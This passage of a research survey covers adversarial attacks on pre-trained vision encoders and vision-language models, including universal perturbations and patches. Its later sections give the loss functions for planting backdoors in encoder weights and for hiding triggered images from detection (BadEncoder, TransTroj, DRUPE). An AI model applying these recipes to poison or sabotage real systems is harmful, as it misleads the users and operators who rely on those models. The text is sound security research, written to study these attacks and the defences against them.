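Pulfer and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on systems with other outputs, again at 40 dB. Retrieval meant finding photos of the same Oxford building, and was scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the right photos come first. CLIP classified images zero-shot, meaning without a trained head. PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, joins the SigLIP encoder to the language model Gemma, and the attack used only SigLIP.

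| System and task | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOv2, retrieval (easy queries, mAP) | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| Giant DINOv2, retrieval (easy queries, mAP) | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot classification (accuracy) | 55.95% | 0.03% |
| PaliGemma, captions (CIDEr) | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| PaliGemma, yes/no questions (accuracy) | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| PaliGemma, counting questions (accuracy) | 72.5% | 38.7% |
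| PaliGemma, other questions (accuracy) | 76.9% | 41.6% |

PaliGemma described one attacked photo, of two black swans on a pond, as "some objects on the surface" in front of a wall. Answers to questions degraded less than captions, perhaps partly because a question itself contains clues. Mei and colleagues found the same gap with LLaVA, whose output gave the user's words an attention weight of 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions. Guessing also gets about half of yes/no questions right if the two answers are equally common, so 76.0% is a larger loss than it looks.

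A better attack method can do more damage with the same access. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) again attacked PaliGemma's encoder, changing the image by at most 3 colour steps, which also gives about 40 dB. PGD cut accuracy on the "other" questions from 77.1% to 51.8%. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages the gradient over many randomly resized, rotated and flipped copies of the image, cut it to 32.7%. The PGD figures in the table are therefore a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do with access only to the encoder.

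Leaving out the language model also makes the attack faster. Mei and colleagues needed 8.5 hours to attack and test a full set of captioning images on LLaVA, compared with 41.9 hours for the strongest attack that went through the whole model. The slower attack was somewhat more effective, lowering the CIDEr score to 3.1 rather than 7.1.

### Attacking attention

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) added a second target inside the encoder, the attention weights. In a transformer, each token computes these weights, which are positive and add up to 1, to determine how much information it takes from every other token. The attack multiplies each last-layer weight for the clean image by the corresponding weight for the altered image, and minimises the average product.

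Suppose a patch's attention weights over three other patches are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the attack leaves them unchanged, the products of the original and attacked weights sum to 0.54. If it shifts them to (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), the sum falls to 0.145. The loss is lowest when each patch attends only to those it originally weighted least.

The full attack also pushes the embedding away from the original, this time by straight-line distance. The printed formula adds this distance to a loss that the attack minimises, which would keep the two embeddings close, so a working version has to subtract it. The attack runs for 250 steps and rescales the two terms at each step to keep them balanced.

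| Task and model | Measure | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | Attack success | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Captions, BLIP-2 | CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation, small DINOv2 | mIoU | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Depth estimation, small DINOv2 | Error | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

The classification test allowed changes of 2 colour steps, and the other tests allowed 8. CIDEr scores here are on a scale 100 times smaller than in the PaliGemma results. With changes of 8 colour steps, the combined attack also cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet photos.

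Silva and colleagues conclude that attacks on attention suit tasks that depend on spatial detail, while attacks on the embedding suit tasks that depend on an image's overall meaning. The captioning results fit this conclusion well. For the small DINOv2, though, both kinds of attack nearly destroyed segmentation, and their depth errors differed by only 4%. Knowing the task still helped considerably for depth, where a task-specific attack raised the error to 2.60, much more than any of the task-agnostic attacks did. The study did not include the patch-token cosine attack that had worked well for Pulfer and colleagues, so it's unclear whether attention is a better target than patch tokens.

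### Pulling features towards a chosen image

All of these attacks are untargeted. Pulfer and colleagues mention a targeted version, which would move the features to a chosen point, but they did not test it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, built one. The attacker picks a "threat image" x_t and trains a second network, the generator G, to produce a perturbation for any image x. The generator's loss is

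$$2\,\|f(x+G(x))-f(x_t)\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

The first term pulls the altered image's features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. The attack also clips each perturbation to a fixed limit.

Pulling an image's features toward those of a threat image has a logical advantage over pushing them away from their original values. If the two images' features match exactly, every head that uses only those features must give both images the same answer, however complicated the head is. Pushing can move the features far without changing the answer.

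Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders, all small ResNet-18 networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with three ten-class image sets. They counted an attack as a success if the classifier gave the altered image the same label as the threat image. With ten classes, the baseline is about 10%. The lowest average success rate was 60.8%, when the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 and the victim classified animal photos. The average was at least 88% in the other eight combinations. Against CLIP, success ranged from 67.7% to 100%.

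Here, "targeted" means only that the classifier gives an altered image the same label as the threat image. One threat image showed a spider, and the attack succeeded on 98.0% of CIFAR-10 images even though CIFAR-10 has no spider class. The classifier had to assign the spider to one of its existing classes, and it assigned the altered images to the same one. An attacker who knows only the encoder can therefore make many inputs get the same label without knowing which label it will be. To get the label "stop sign", the attacker must know that the victim has that class and choose a threat image that the victim's head will assign to it, which makes this a target-class attack in terms of what the attacker knows.

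The right measure of distance also depends on the aim. Mei and colleagues pushed features away in LLaVA much more effectively with cosine similarity than with straight-line distance (CIDEr of 7.1 against 39.6). Lei and colleagues, who pulled features towards a threat image, found cosine similarity unreliable. It gave 100% success on some encoders and 0% on others, while straight-line distance never fell below 73% in the same comparison. They suggest this is because cosine similarity does not measure vector length. A head's scores usually depend on length as well as direction, so matching only the direction may not be enough to copy an answer.

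Replacing the generator with one fixed perturbation for all images cut the average success rate on animal photos from almost 100% to 9.1%, which is no better than chance.

### When the victim's system differs from the attacker's copy

Most of the near-total failures above come from white-box tests in which the attacker has the victim's exact encoder and the altered image reaches it unchanged. Success proves that a harmful change within the budget exists for that combination of encoder, head and image. It does not give a failure rate for deployed systems, whose owners may retrain the encoder, compress or resize uploads, or keep their choice of encoder secret. Many of the heads were also single linear layers that the researchers trained themselves. The tests on PaliGemma and LLaVA partly address this limitation, because these models use a language model with billions of parameters in place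 of the head.

Retraining makes a large difference. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet and then attacked them with images computed using the original public versions. The figures show accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, attacked | LoRA, attacked | Full fine-tuning, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
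| MAE | 71.5% | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 85.8% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection. Within the encoder, it changed only the query and value weights, which help compute and apply attention. The attack mostly failed after full fine-tuning, but the remaining harm is uncertain because Pulfer and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the fine-tuned models.

Lei and colleagues got a very different result. They fine-tuned six of their small encoders on a ten-class image set, and the targeted attack still succeeded 84% of the time on one and at least 99% on the other five. They attribute this to the encoders' weights hardly changing during fine-tuning. If so, knowing that an encoder was fully fine-tuned isn't enough to predict whether an attack will survive, and studies should report how far the weights moved. The two experiments also differ in the attack, the size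 of the encoder and the amount of new training data, so we can't tell which of these mattered most.

Pulfer and colleagues tested every pairing of their 18 models at 40 dB and found that attacks computed on one encoder usually did little to encoders from other families. Images altered to fool the base DINOv2 reduced the accuracy of the base version of the original DINO only from 85.0% to 84.6%. Attacks transferred better within a family, but unevenly. Those computed on the giant DINOv2 cut the base version's accuracy from 90.5% to 57.1%, while those computed on the small one cut it only to 82.6%. Attacks also transferred more strongly between some pairs from different families, for no obvious reason. The small DINO's accuracy fell to 50.3% on images altered for the small MSN, but stayed at about 80% on images altered for any DINOv2 or MAE model.

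These results depend on the budget and the search method. At 32 dB, where the typical change is 6.4 colour steps, PGD on the iBOT encoder left MSN at 75.1% and DINOv2 at 85.5%, while SIA left them at 17.9% and 39.2%. Pulfer and colleagues did not report testing SIA on fully fine-tuned encoders, so the protection in the table above may partly reflect a weak attack.

Other studies also found that transfer varies widely. Silva and colleagues altered images to fool a CLIP ViT, but on a CLIP with a convolutional encoder, these images caused only 6.4% of text searches to miss the top result. Mei and colleagues altered images by up to 16 colour steps to attack CLIP. The images cut MiniGPT-4's CIDEr from 96.7 to 55.2, but Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2. Computing the attack on an adversarially trained CLIP worked better and lowered the scores to 8.9 and 101.4, respectively. Attacks from Lei and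 colleagues' generator transferred with success rates between 3.6% and 99.9%, though all their encoders shared one architecture and training set. In video, *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) reports that attacks built on the embeddings of open video models also work on task-specific models derived from them and on multimodal language models, across 24 tasks.

Ordinary image processing can also undo an attack. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not survive resizing or flipping, which they say limits its real-world impact. Belousov and colleagues later measured this effect on the small DINOv2 model. PGD cut retrieval from 84.5 to 0.5 mAP, but flipping the attacked image horizontally before it reached the encoder brought the score back to 82.0. Against SIA, the same flip brought it back only to 4.0. With JPEG compression, the score was 82.7 after PGD and 12.8 after SIA. So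 it is mainly plain PGD that is fragile, and a victim can't rely on routine processing to stop an attacker who plans for it.

The head trained on top of an encoder also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders. Against the DINOv2 detector, neither its own attack nor ordinary PGD succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.1% accuracy that Pulfer and colleagues measured on the same model family. The detector may instead separate real from generated images along a few directions in feature space, and these attacks may not have moved the features far enough along them.

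## Experiments with one perturbation for many images and models

A universal perturbation needs only one search, which the attacker can finish in advance, whereas an attack on single images needs a new search for each image. The attacker then adds the same pattern to every image, without seeing the images beforehand or running the encoder again, which makes live video a practical target. The pattern can also be a patch, a small visible area that an attacker could print as a sticker. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that someone who sticks a patch on roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing car uses. The attacker would therefore ideally have one pattern that works on many models as well as many images.

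### Searching without labels

For n images, the attacker looks for the single perturbation δ that moves the features most on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here D is a measure of distance and ε is the largest allowed change to any colour value. A per-image attack can choose the best δ for each term separately, so with a perfect search it always does at least as well as a universal attack. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) compares the two for patches on vision-language models. The universal version needed more queries to the model and had a lower success rate, because different images are sensitive in different places. Lei and colleagues' targeted attack had failed almost completely when they replaced its generator with one fixed perturbation.

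The lack of labels is a separate difficulty. The original method for universal perturbations processes images one at a time, finding the smallest extra change that would alter the classifier's prediction for each image and adding it to δ. An encoder doesn't predict classes, so the attacker can't tell when an image has crossed a decision boundary.

### AdvEncoder and pre-trained adversarial perturbations

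Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, addressed both problems with an attack called AdvEncoder. They feed a fixed block of random noise into a generator network, which turns it into one perturbation or patch. They then add the result to surrogate images, which stand in for the victim's unknown data, and train the generator on three losses:

- A contrastive loss pushes the features of each altered image away from those of the original.
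- A high-frequency loss rewards changes to fine texture. It is −‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖, where H is a filter that keeps only fine detail.
- A quality loss keeps the overall change small.

The high-frequency loss is meant to partly substitute for the missing labels, since neural networks rely heavily on texture to tell classes apart. If H is linear, as ordinary high-pass filters are, the loss reduces to −‖H(δ)‖ and favours fine-textured perturbations regardless of the image.

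Zhou and colleagues attacked small ResNet-18 encoders from 14 pre-training methods, including SimCLR and DINO. Half the encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. They tested the encoders on four classification datasets. Perturbations of up to 10 colour steps succeeded between 30% and 97% of the time. Patches covering 3% of the image succeeded between 56% and 99.7% of the time.

In some of these tests, the surrogate images came from the same dataset as the victim's images or the encoder's training data, which made the attack easier than "no knowledge of the data" suggests. The following table excludes those tests. Each range covers the 14 pre-training methods.

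| Encoder's training data | Attacker's images | Victim's task | Perturbation success | Patch success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | STL10 (ten object classes) | 45–68% | 82–92% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 64–82% | 91–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | STL10 | 34–89% | 56–90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Traffic signs | 73–97% | 87–99% |

Many of the patch results on STL10 are close to 90%, the error rate of a classifier that gives every image the same label. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' plots, in which the altered images form one cluster away from all the normal ones. The patch probably works by replacing the image's features with its own.

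Zhou and colleagues also rank MoCo and SimCLR as the more robust pre-training methods and SupCon among the weaker, but the ranking doesn't hold across training data. Average perturbation success against SupCon was the highest among the CIFAR-10 encoders (88%) and the lowest among the ImageNet encoders (67%).

AdvEncoder also damaged image retrieval, reducing mean average precision on STL10 from 63–81% to 22–25%. The attack still worked on encoders that were pre-trained with one version of MoCo and then fully fine-tuned.

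Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, had designed their attack (PAP) around fine-tuning from the start. They measured how far each layer's weights moved when a victim fine-tuned the model, and found that the early layers moved least. Their attack therefore ignores the final features and makes the first layer's output as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_1(x+\delta)\|^2$$

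where f₁(x) is the output of the first layer. The strongest version also adds δ to random noise with varying brightness and contrast, so that it doesn't depend too closely on the statistics of one dataset. The attacker needs the encoder's pre-training images, in this case ImageNet, whereas AdvEncoder can use other pictures.

Ban and Dong fine-tuned three models on ten classification tasks each and added perturbations of up to about 13 colour steps. The average success rate was 77.8% for a ResNet-50, 72.2% for a ResNet-101 and 95.3% for a ViT pre-trained with MAE. Success rates varied widely between tasks. On house-number digits, the ResNet-101 got only 11.4% of the attacked images wrong.

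These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength. The success rate is the error rate on attacked images, so it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Ban and Dong also saved perturbations at four points in the search and reported the best result, but an attacker without the victim's model could not tell which was best. The ViT's 99% error rate on CIFAR-10 is also odd, because random guessing among ten equally common classes would get only 90% wrong.

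Attacking the early layers worked better only when the victim fine-tuned the model. On ImageNet itself, the middle layers were the best target. Pulfer and colleagues, who mostly attacked frozen encoders, got their best results from the last layer. The best layer to attack therefore depends on how the victim adapts the encoder, which the attacker may not know.

Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder and PAP on six ImageNet encoders, using CIFAR-10 as the attacker's images and STL10 as the task. AdvEncoder's perturbation succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, and the best PAP variant for each encoder succeeded 31% to 54% of the time. PAP was designed to use the pre-training images, which it did not have in this comparison.

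### One perturbation for many CLIP models

AdvEncoder and PAP both give the attacker access to the victim's own encoder. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows less than even the "encoder only" attacker. This attacker knows only that the victim uses some version of CLIP, and computes a single perturbation on a pool of other CLIP encoders that anyone can download.

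The loss is the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after the attack, averaged over several encoders. Running all the encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer picks a few of them each time. It gives encoder i the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where R_i is a running average of the similarity for that encoder, n_i is how often the search has picked it and n is the total number of picks. A high R_i means that the perturbation does not yet fool the encoder. The second term favours encoders that the search has neglected. After 100 picks, an encoder with a similarity of 0.3 and 4 picks would score 1.82, ahead of one with a similarity of 0.8 and 20 picks, which would score 1.48.

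Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation, which changed colour values by up to 12 steps, on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. Five were OpenAI's, and the others included SigLIP and much larger models trained elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also tested it on four vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool.

The success rate here is the relative drop from the clean score, (clean − attacked)/clean. A success rate of 63.4% could mean that accuracy fell from 70% to about 26%.

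| Encoders in the pool | Nine CLIP encoders, average of eight datasets | Nine CLIP encoders, ImageNet | LLaVA, captions | MiniGPT-4, captions | BLIP-2, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% |

A plain cosine loss on one encoder was nearly as good as the best older method, which averaged 51.6% on the same eight datasets. Most of the improvement came from the first 16 encoders. Choosing encoders at random from the same pool of 16 gave 66.9%, so the variety of encoders explains about 18 of the 21 points gained over a single encoder, and the scoring rule about 2. Huang and colleagues nevertheless credit their scoring rule for the attack's success.

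The attack also takes little compute. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one at each step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0 GPU-days.

The kind of encoder in the pool also matters, since perturbations computed on ViTs transferred to convolutional encoders but those computed on convolutional encoders had little effect on ViTs. With the largest pool, success rates ranged from 4.0% to 67.3% across the four vision-language models and four datasets of captions and questions. The lowest rate was for MiniGPT-4 on questions about photos taken by blind people, where a pool of 32 encoders did slightly better.

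Many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsense text, even though the attack has no target. CLIP encoders match them with quite different concepts, such as cheese. Huang and colleagues also built a targeted version that moves every image's embedding towards that of a sentence the attacker chose. This can make a vision-language model describe unrelated photos in terms of that sentence.

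*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes universal patches for vision-language models, including a targeted patch computed on one model and tested on three others, and a LLaVA patch computed on one dataset and tested on two more. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) extends the idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Patches from older methods came to resemble the robot's gripper, which tied them to one robot and scene. The new method instead attacks features, attention, and the match between image and text. The paper reports that its patch transfers to unseen models and other tasks, and from simulation to physical robots.

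### Video models

Video has received much less attention. Only 4 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogued in detail were specifically about attacks on video. *From Pretrain to Pain* (AAAI, March 2026) tests one attack on 24 tasks. The attack computes a new perturbation for each video, so it isn't universal, but it needs only the video and the public video encoder.

The attack simultaneously increases the distance between clean and altered features, a contrastive loss that compares each frame with frames from the whole batch in both directions, and the difference between the features of neighbouring altered frames. The last of these breaks up the continuity that video models rely on. The attack changes no colour value by more than 8 steps.

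One task was to find when actions begin and end in sports videos. Three of the four victim models used features from a frozen VideoMAE encoder, and the fourth, AdaTAD, used a fine-tuned version. The attacker had access only to the original public encoder.

| Attack | Frozen encoder, three detectors (mAP) | Fine-tuned encoder, AdaTAD (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50–50 | 53.2 |
| Basic gradient attack | 7–8 | 21.1 |
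| Full attack | 0.1–0.4 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning gave some protection against the basic attack but little against the full one. This supports the earlier suspicion that part of the protection measured with plain PGD was due to the weakness of the attack.

The other 23 tasks were sets of questions about videos. On 20 of them, the attack changed an average of 42.1% of the model VideoLLaVA's correct answers. Basic gradient steps changed 29.5%, and even the weakest attack tested changed 15.8%, so almost any perturbation may change some of these answers. On action recognition, perturbations computed on SigLIP with a budget of 16 colour steps changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's, both commercial models.

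### Promptable segmentation

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box. *DarkSAM* (2024) points out that older universal attacks on segmentation needed a label for every pixel. SAM's outlines have no class labels, and an attack on SAM also has to work wherever the user clicks.

*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) describes an attack that works whatever the prompt. It also computes a universal version jointly on a set of training images, and this version spoiled the model's outlines in images outside the set too. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) used a contrastive loss and found that the attacked outlines shrank when the user gave a point and grew when the user gave a box. DarkSAM then attacked both the pixels and their frequency content.

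SAM2, which also handles video, was much harder to attack with DarkSAM. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that DarkSAM cut SAM's mIoU by 98% relative to its clean score but SAM2's by only 22%. The smaller drop could mean that the perturbation failed to transfer or that the method suits SAM2 badly. Their later comparison suggests the method is the problem, because DarkSAM remained weak when they recomputed it and six other attacks on SAM2 itself. It still left mIoU between 52% and 68% on three video datasets with point prompts, compared with a clean average above 76%.

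One reason is that SAM2 stores features from earlier frames and uses them to outline the object in the current one. Altering a single frame did little harm. Zhou and colleagues' own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one perturbation to every frame. The perturbation makes the features of successive frames differ as much as possible and pushes them away from the original features. It cut mIoU to between 34% and 42% in the same comparison, with a limit of 10 colour steps.

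SAM3 also accepts short phrases, such as an object's name, and first estimates the probability that the object is present. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack this estimate in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. Their perturbation, AdvPCS, pushes the estimated probability towards 1% for point, box and text prompts together. They computed perturbations from one dataset and tested them on SAM3 and two variants.

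With text prompts, average mIoU on videos fell from 70.2% to 4.6%. With box prompts it fell less, to between 27% and 42% on three other datasets, perhaps because a box already gives the model the object's location. Zhou and colleagues also adapted the older attack UAP-SAM2 to SAM3, where it was enough to ruin text-prompted video segmentation, leaving it at 1.2%, compared with 0.0% for AdvPCS.

UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS use the model's segmentation outputs as well as its encoder, and AdvPCS also uses the detector's outputs, so the attacker knows the task family. Zhou and colleagues warn that AdvPCS may not work on SAM or SAM2, which have no such detector.

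### Other tasks or other encoders

The evidence is stronger for transfer between tasks that share an encoder than for transfer between encoders. An attacker who has the victim's original encoder needs no other source model. AdvEncoder disrupted both classification and retrieval this way, and the video attack nearly disabled three detectors. PAP and the attack on AdaTAD show that such attacks can still work after fine-tuning, although the house-number result shows that they sometimes fail. Universal perturbations have been tested on a narrower range of tasks than per-input attacks, since AdvEncoder and PAP were mostly tested on image classification.

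Perturbations transferred reliably between encoders only when they were made using a pool of models, and even then the results on vision-language models varied widely. All nine CLIP models that X-Transfer attacked had, like those in the pool, learned by matching images with text, so its results give no reason to expect the same perturbation to work on DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

*From Pretrain to Pain* allows a rough comparison of two attacks on the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. X-Transfer changed 32.2% of the model's correct answers about videos, while a standard gradient attack on SigLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-NeXT uses, changed 59.1%. The gradient attack also computed a new perturbation for every video, so the gap reflects both X-Transfer's lack of access to the encoder and its reuse of one perturbation.

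The victim's images can affect the success rate as much as either kind of transfer. With only one source encoder, Huang and colleagues' perturbation averaged a success rate of 88.3% on CIFAR-100 but 19.2% on STL10 across the same nine victims.

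## Experiments that write backdoors into encoder weights

Universal perturbations only exploit weaknesses the victim's encoder already has, but an attacker who can change the encoder's weights can train it to respond to almost any trigger, such as a plain white square. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) did this to ImageNet networks that other developers reuse as feature extractors. Two years later, Jia and colleagues did it to encoders trained without labels. Later attacks usually build on their method, BadEncoder, or are compared with it.

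### BadEncoder

The attacker starts from a clean encoder f and alters a copy of it, f′. They need a trigger e, some unlabelled surrogate images and a reference image r, which is a picture of the class they want the victim's classifier to output. A photo of a truck from the internet will do. Gradient descent then changes the weights of f′ to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. With one reference image and n surrogate images, the three terms are

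$$L_0=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\cos\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1=-\cos\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\cos\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

where x ⊕ e is the image x with the trigger pasted on. L₀ pulls the features of every triggered image towards those of the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image's own features where the original encoder put them, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images. Jia and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight.

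They also left out each term in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a victim who sorts STL10 photos into ten classes. Without a backdoor, the trigger succeeded 10.4% of the time on this task.

| Term left out | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| L₀ | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| L₁ | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| L₂ | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Leaving out L₁ only weakened the attack, although Jia and colleagues call all three terms necessary for a high success rate. Without L₁, the features of the reference image and the triggered images can shift together until the victim's head no longer classifies them as "truck". Leaving out L₂ is worse because a useless encoder that gave every image the reference image's original features would score perfectly on the other two terms. Training did not go that far, but the resulting classifier misclassified the reference image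 itself.

In the main tests, Jia and colleagues froze the altered encoder and trained a small head with two hidden layers on clean images. They attacked their own SimCLR encoders, a SimCLR encoder Google trained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP. The baseline was the success rate of the same trigger on the unaltered encoder.

| Encoder | Victim's task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Baseline | Attack success |
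|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.8%, 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 58.5%, 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| Google | Traffic signs | 76.5%, 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| Google | STL10 | 95.7%, 95.7% | 10.2% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, trained head | Traffic signs | 82.4%, 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| CLIP, trained head | STL10 | 97.1%, 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
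| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.6%, 92.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.7%, 11.2% | 53.6% | 100.0% |

The last row is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect, because zero-shot CLIP could barely classify house numbers and already gave the target answer for more than half the images. In the other rows, the backdoor clearly caused the change. With the small encoder, accuracy on house numbers rose by 11 points, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the features for this noisy dataset. A victim who compared encoders by accuracy on this dataset would have preferred the backdoored one.

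The default trigger was an easily visible white square of 10 × 10 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, about 10% of its area. For Google's encoder, the square was 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 5%. Smaller squares sometimes worked, and 3 × 3 pixels were enough for house numbers. For traffic signs, the smallest effective square was 10 × 10 with the CIFAR-10 encoder and 3 × 3 with one trained on STL10.

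The choice of surrogate images matters less. When Jia and colleagues used photos of food instead of images from the encoder's own training set, the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 93.3% on traffic signs and from 98.3% to 84.8% on house numbers.

The choice of reference image can decide whether the attack works. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photos from the internet. The first gave 99.7% success, the second 11.6% and the third 0.2%. The victim's classifier misclassified the second and third photos, so a trigger tied to either led to the wrong class. Success with the third was far below the 10% expected from a useless trigger, which suggests that the trigger was very effective at moving images to another class. Using all three photos raised success to 99.2%. An attacker can't check how the victim's classifier will label a photo, so using several is a sensible precaution.

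One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When each of three tasks had a different coloured square as its trigger, the attack success rate was 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks.

### Aiming at a class or at a feature vector

Zhang and colleagues' neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA) uses no reference image. It adds a term to the pre-training loss that trains the encoder to output a fixed vector for each of six triggers, with the vectors far apart from one another. For images, the triggers are small chessboard patches. The vectors don't represent classes, so the attacker does not need to guess a class.

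The drawback is that a trigger's label depends on the victim's training. The victim's head starts from random weights and learns its decision boundaries from clean images, whose encodings may never be close to the attacker's vectors. Chance therefore partly determines which side of a boundary a vector falls on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training the same task again with a different random seed could change a trigger's label.

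A rough calculation shows why this matters more when there are many classes. Suppose each of six vectors lands in one of c classes independently and with equal probability. The chance that at least one lands in the class the attacker wants is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{6}$$

If each of the six triggers leads to a random class, the chance that at least one leads to the attacker's target class is 98% for two classes, 47% for ten and 13% for 43 kinds of traffic sign. The real chance can be lower. When Zhang and colleagues used a VGG network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, all six triggers led to the same class in two of their three tasks. They saw the same pattern in other networks with batch normalisation, including ResNet.

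Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, criticise NeuBA on these grounds. They plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images and found that none of NeuBA's vectors fell among the dogs, so an attacker who wanted "dog" had no trigger for it. Their own attack, TransTroj, returns to reference images and works in two stages:

1. Average the features of ten pictures of the target class. With the clean encoder frozen, search for one faint perturbation, of at most 10 colour steps, that moves any image's features towards this average.
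2. Freeze the perturbation, which is now the trigger, and alter the encoder's weights so that triggered images move closer still. A second loss term keeps the features of clean images unchanged.

The first stage is meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. A white-square trigger never appears in the victim's data, so fine-tuning may erase the encoder's response to it. If the trigger already resembles the target class, the victim's pictures of that class may help preserve the link. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for 20 epochs on six tasks. With a Vision Transformer, TransTroj succeeded at least 99.4% of the time, NeuBA 56% to 82% and BadEncoder less than 1%.

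One trigger can work on several tasks if the tasks share a class. A "sunflower" trigger succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on three image collections that all contained sunflowers.

Wang and colleagues describe TransTroj as task-agnostic and NeuBA as only partly so. They call an attack task-agnostic if it produces the chosen class in any task that includes that class. NeuBA is closer to task-agnostic when attacks are compared by what the attacker has to know, because it needs only the encoder, while BadEncoder and TransTroj need a class that some victim will use. However, NeuBA's attacker cannot choose the label in advance.

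In practice, the two designs overlap. A traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder with a "truck" backdoor would treat truck-like features much as Lei and colleagues' classifiers treated the spider, so the trigger may still reliably produce some unknown label. Jia and colleagues measured only clean accuracy on tasks they had not targeted, so their tests don't show how often this happens.

### Hiding triggered images among clean ones

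BadEncoder's first loss term pulls every triggered image toward the same point in embedding space, which creates a conspicuous cluster. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between two triggered images, compared with 0.27 between two clean images. The cluster also lay outside the region clean images occupy. The distance between the two distributions was 0.107, about 14 times the distance between two random samples of clean images.

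A classifier does not need such precision. Any point on the right side of the decision boundary gives the target label, so the attacker can scatter triggered images across the whole region of the target class. Tao and colleagues' attack, DRUPE, does this with three changes to the training:

- It estimates how clean features are distributed and moves the triggered ones towards that distribution. The measure of the gap is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of features onto many lines and compares their positions along each line.
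- It keeps the spread of the clean features fixed. Otherwise, training could close the gap by distorting the features of clean images.
- It spreads the triggered images out to imitate the target class, whose distribution it estimates from a few reference images.

Compared with earlier attacks, DRUPE made the gap between clean and triggered features 10 times smaller and the similarity among triggered images 3 times smaller, with comparable accuracy and attack success. The attacker still has to know the target class, and now also needs a reasonable idea of how varied that class's images are.

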